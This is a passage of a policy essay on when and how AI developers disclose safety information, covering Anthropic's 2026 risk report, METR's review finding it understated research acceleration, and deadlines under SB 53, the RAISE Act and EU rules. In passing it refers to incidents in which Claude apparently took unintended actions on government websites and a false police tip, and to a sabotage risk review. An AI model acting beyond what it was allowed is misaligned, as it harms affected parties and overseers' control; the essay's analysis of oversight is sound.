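In July Anthropic also promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one incident within a week. Anyone can check whether it kept that promise, and the transcript includes details that a developer with more to hide would have preferred to withhold. The transcript therefore adds more credibility than a general assurance would, but only about that incident.

### A punctual report with a late number

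Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report on schedule, on 14 August, but its contents are disputed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible, though it considered the central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

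According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

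The public learned this on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the August report. The delay should be measured from when Anthropic learned the facts, because it already had the private estimate when it published the vaguer one. A possible honest reason is that exact figures help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave this reason for the redactions in METR's later study, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a road map for going faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That explains why the company would hide the causes of the speed-up, but it is a weaker reason for describing 1.97 as less than two.

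"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but also of 1.2. A trusting reader who thought any figure between one and two equally likely would guess 1.5. Milgrom's sceptical reader would reason that if Anthropic wanted the acceleration to seem small and could prove a figure of 1.4, it would have chosen a limit lower than two. The sceptic would therefore infer a figure close to two, which matches the private version. This reasoning fails if companies with low figures also keep them secret for commercial reasons, so the sceptic could be wrong about another developer.

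METR's own estimate for October is that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate because it is redacted, so they have to consider METR's incentives. METR takes donations and no payment from the companies, but it depends on them for access to their models and data. That might tempt it to be gentle, so its criticism of Anthropic's report is easier to believe than praise would have been.

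By November the August report was also out of date, because it covered models only up to 15 July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists two unreleased models that finished training after that, one in August or September and the other in September or October. In Kolb and Zhou's terms, the evidence had a verifiable date but described a state that was changing quickly. METR limited its agreement about low risk to the July models.

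Of the later actions in these cases, letting METR examine the private data comes closest to a costly signal. A developer with a less accurate public report would have had more to lose from a reviewer who could compare the public and private versions. McCandlish wrote that the work with METR began earlier in the year, so Anthropic agreed to it before either side knew what METR would conclude. Anthropic's right to redact made agreeing less risky, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It would be consistent with the theory for readers to think better of Anthropic's willingness to submit to checks but worse of the August report.

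On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so making the announcement there carried a legal risk that a blog post might not have. The filing came before the company's shares went on sale that month, so investors could consider it before buying.

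### Laws and promises that set a date

As signed in September 2025, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it makes a new frontier model available to others. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of how the model compares with its rivals, so OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 would be irrelevant under SB 53. Calling a release a preview would also do little to avoid the requirement, because the exception covers only access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

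SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or to inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's narrow definition of a critical incident would not cover the false police tip. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its public documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

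New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter limit, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the false police tip had counted as an incident under both laws, Anthropic's nine-day delay would have been within California's limit but over New York's.

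The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market. The office can accept the full report up to 15 working days later if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. After a serious incident, a first report is due within two to 15 days of the company learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. The reports are mainly for the regulator, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

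The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is mainly about checks on AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards exist. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the Trump administration announced that it now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by incidents.

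Some companies have set their own publication schedules. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company can change the policy at any time, so readers have to trust the company. Anthropic has also started to publish regular figures on how much of its research AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the first figures put the share of research led by its model Claude at 26% in August. Once a developer starts publishing such figures regularly, readers can notice if it stops.

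### What a fixed date changes

When nothing fixes the date, a prompt report is a choice and can be a good sign. Once the law requires it, careless developers publish on time as well. Suppose readers start at even odds that a developer is careful:

| Rule | Careful developers on time | Careless developers on time | Belief after a punctual report | Belief after a late report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
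| No due date | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Due date with penalties | 98% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.17 |

With a due date, publishing on time barely raises the belief that a developer is careful, while publishing late lowers it more than it would without one. Lateness has this larger effect only if careless developers miss the date more often, relative to careful ones, than they would be late without a rule. If 98% of both kinds met the date, missing it would not help tell them apart. Investors' reactions to companies that miss the legal deadline for their accounts suggest that a missed date is usually informative, but no comparable data exist for AI developers.

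A late incident report is more likely to be an honest mistake than a late model report, because the deadline for a model report is tied to the release, which the developer can delay. A careful developer whose tests overrun can comply with SB 53 by releasing the model later. It can't postpone an incident that has already happened, and it may need more than 72 hours to understand it.

Counting the reporting deadline from discovery creates another problem, because a developer that doesn't look for incidents never has to report any, and one that finds them late can still meet the deadline. To judge whether a developer is careful, a reader needs the dates of both the incident and its discovery, and some assurance that the developer was looking for incidents in between. Laws can reduce this problem by requiring monitoring and records that make the discovery date verifiable.

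When the publication date is fixed, a developer with bad results can no longer wait, but it can write less, choose vaguer words, redact more or argue that a model falls outside the definition. The models of disclosure make this a reasonable expectation, although the evidence so far doesn't link it to deadlines. Gemini 2.5 Pro's card was late and lacked detail, and critics made similar complaints about the short card for Meta's Llama 4, but neither company faced a legal deadline. Rules about content and penalties for false statements therefore matter more once the date is fixed.

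A safety report published on release day also has limits. Users can read it before deciding whether to use the model, but nobody has had time to check it, as with a scandal that breaks on the eve of an election. It also can't include evidence from after the release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR based its confidence partly on the model's having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A law could address both limits by requiring one report some weeks before release and an update some weeks after.

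An evaluator can also set the date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. None of them could pick a flattering moment to publish, though each could have declined to take part. The auditors under the White House accord could similarly check test logs and discovery dates at times the company doesn't choose. How much this helps the public will depend on whether the auditors can publish a disagreement without the company's permission.
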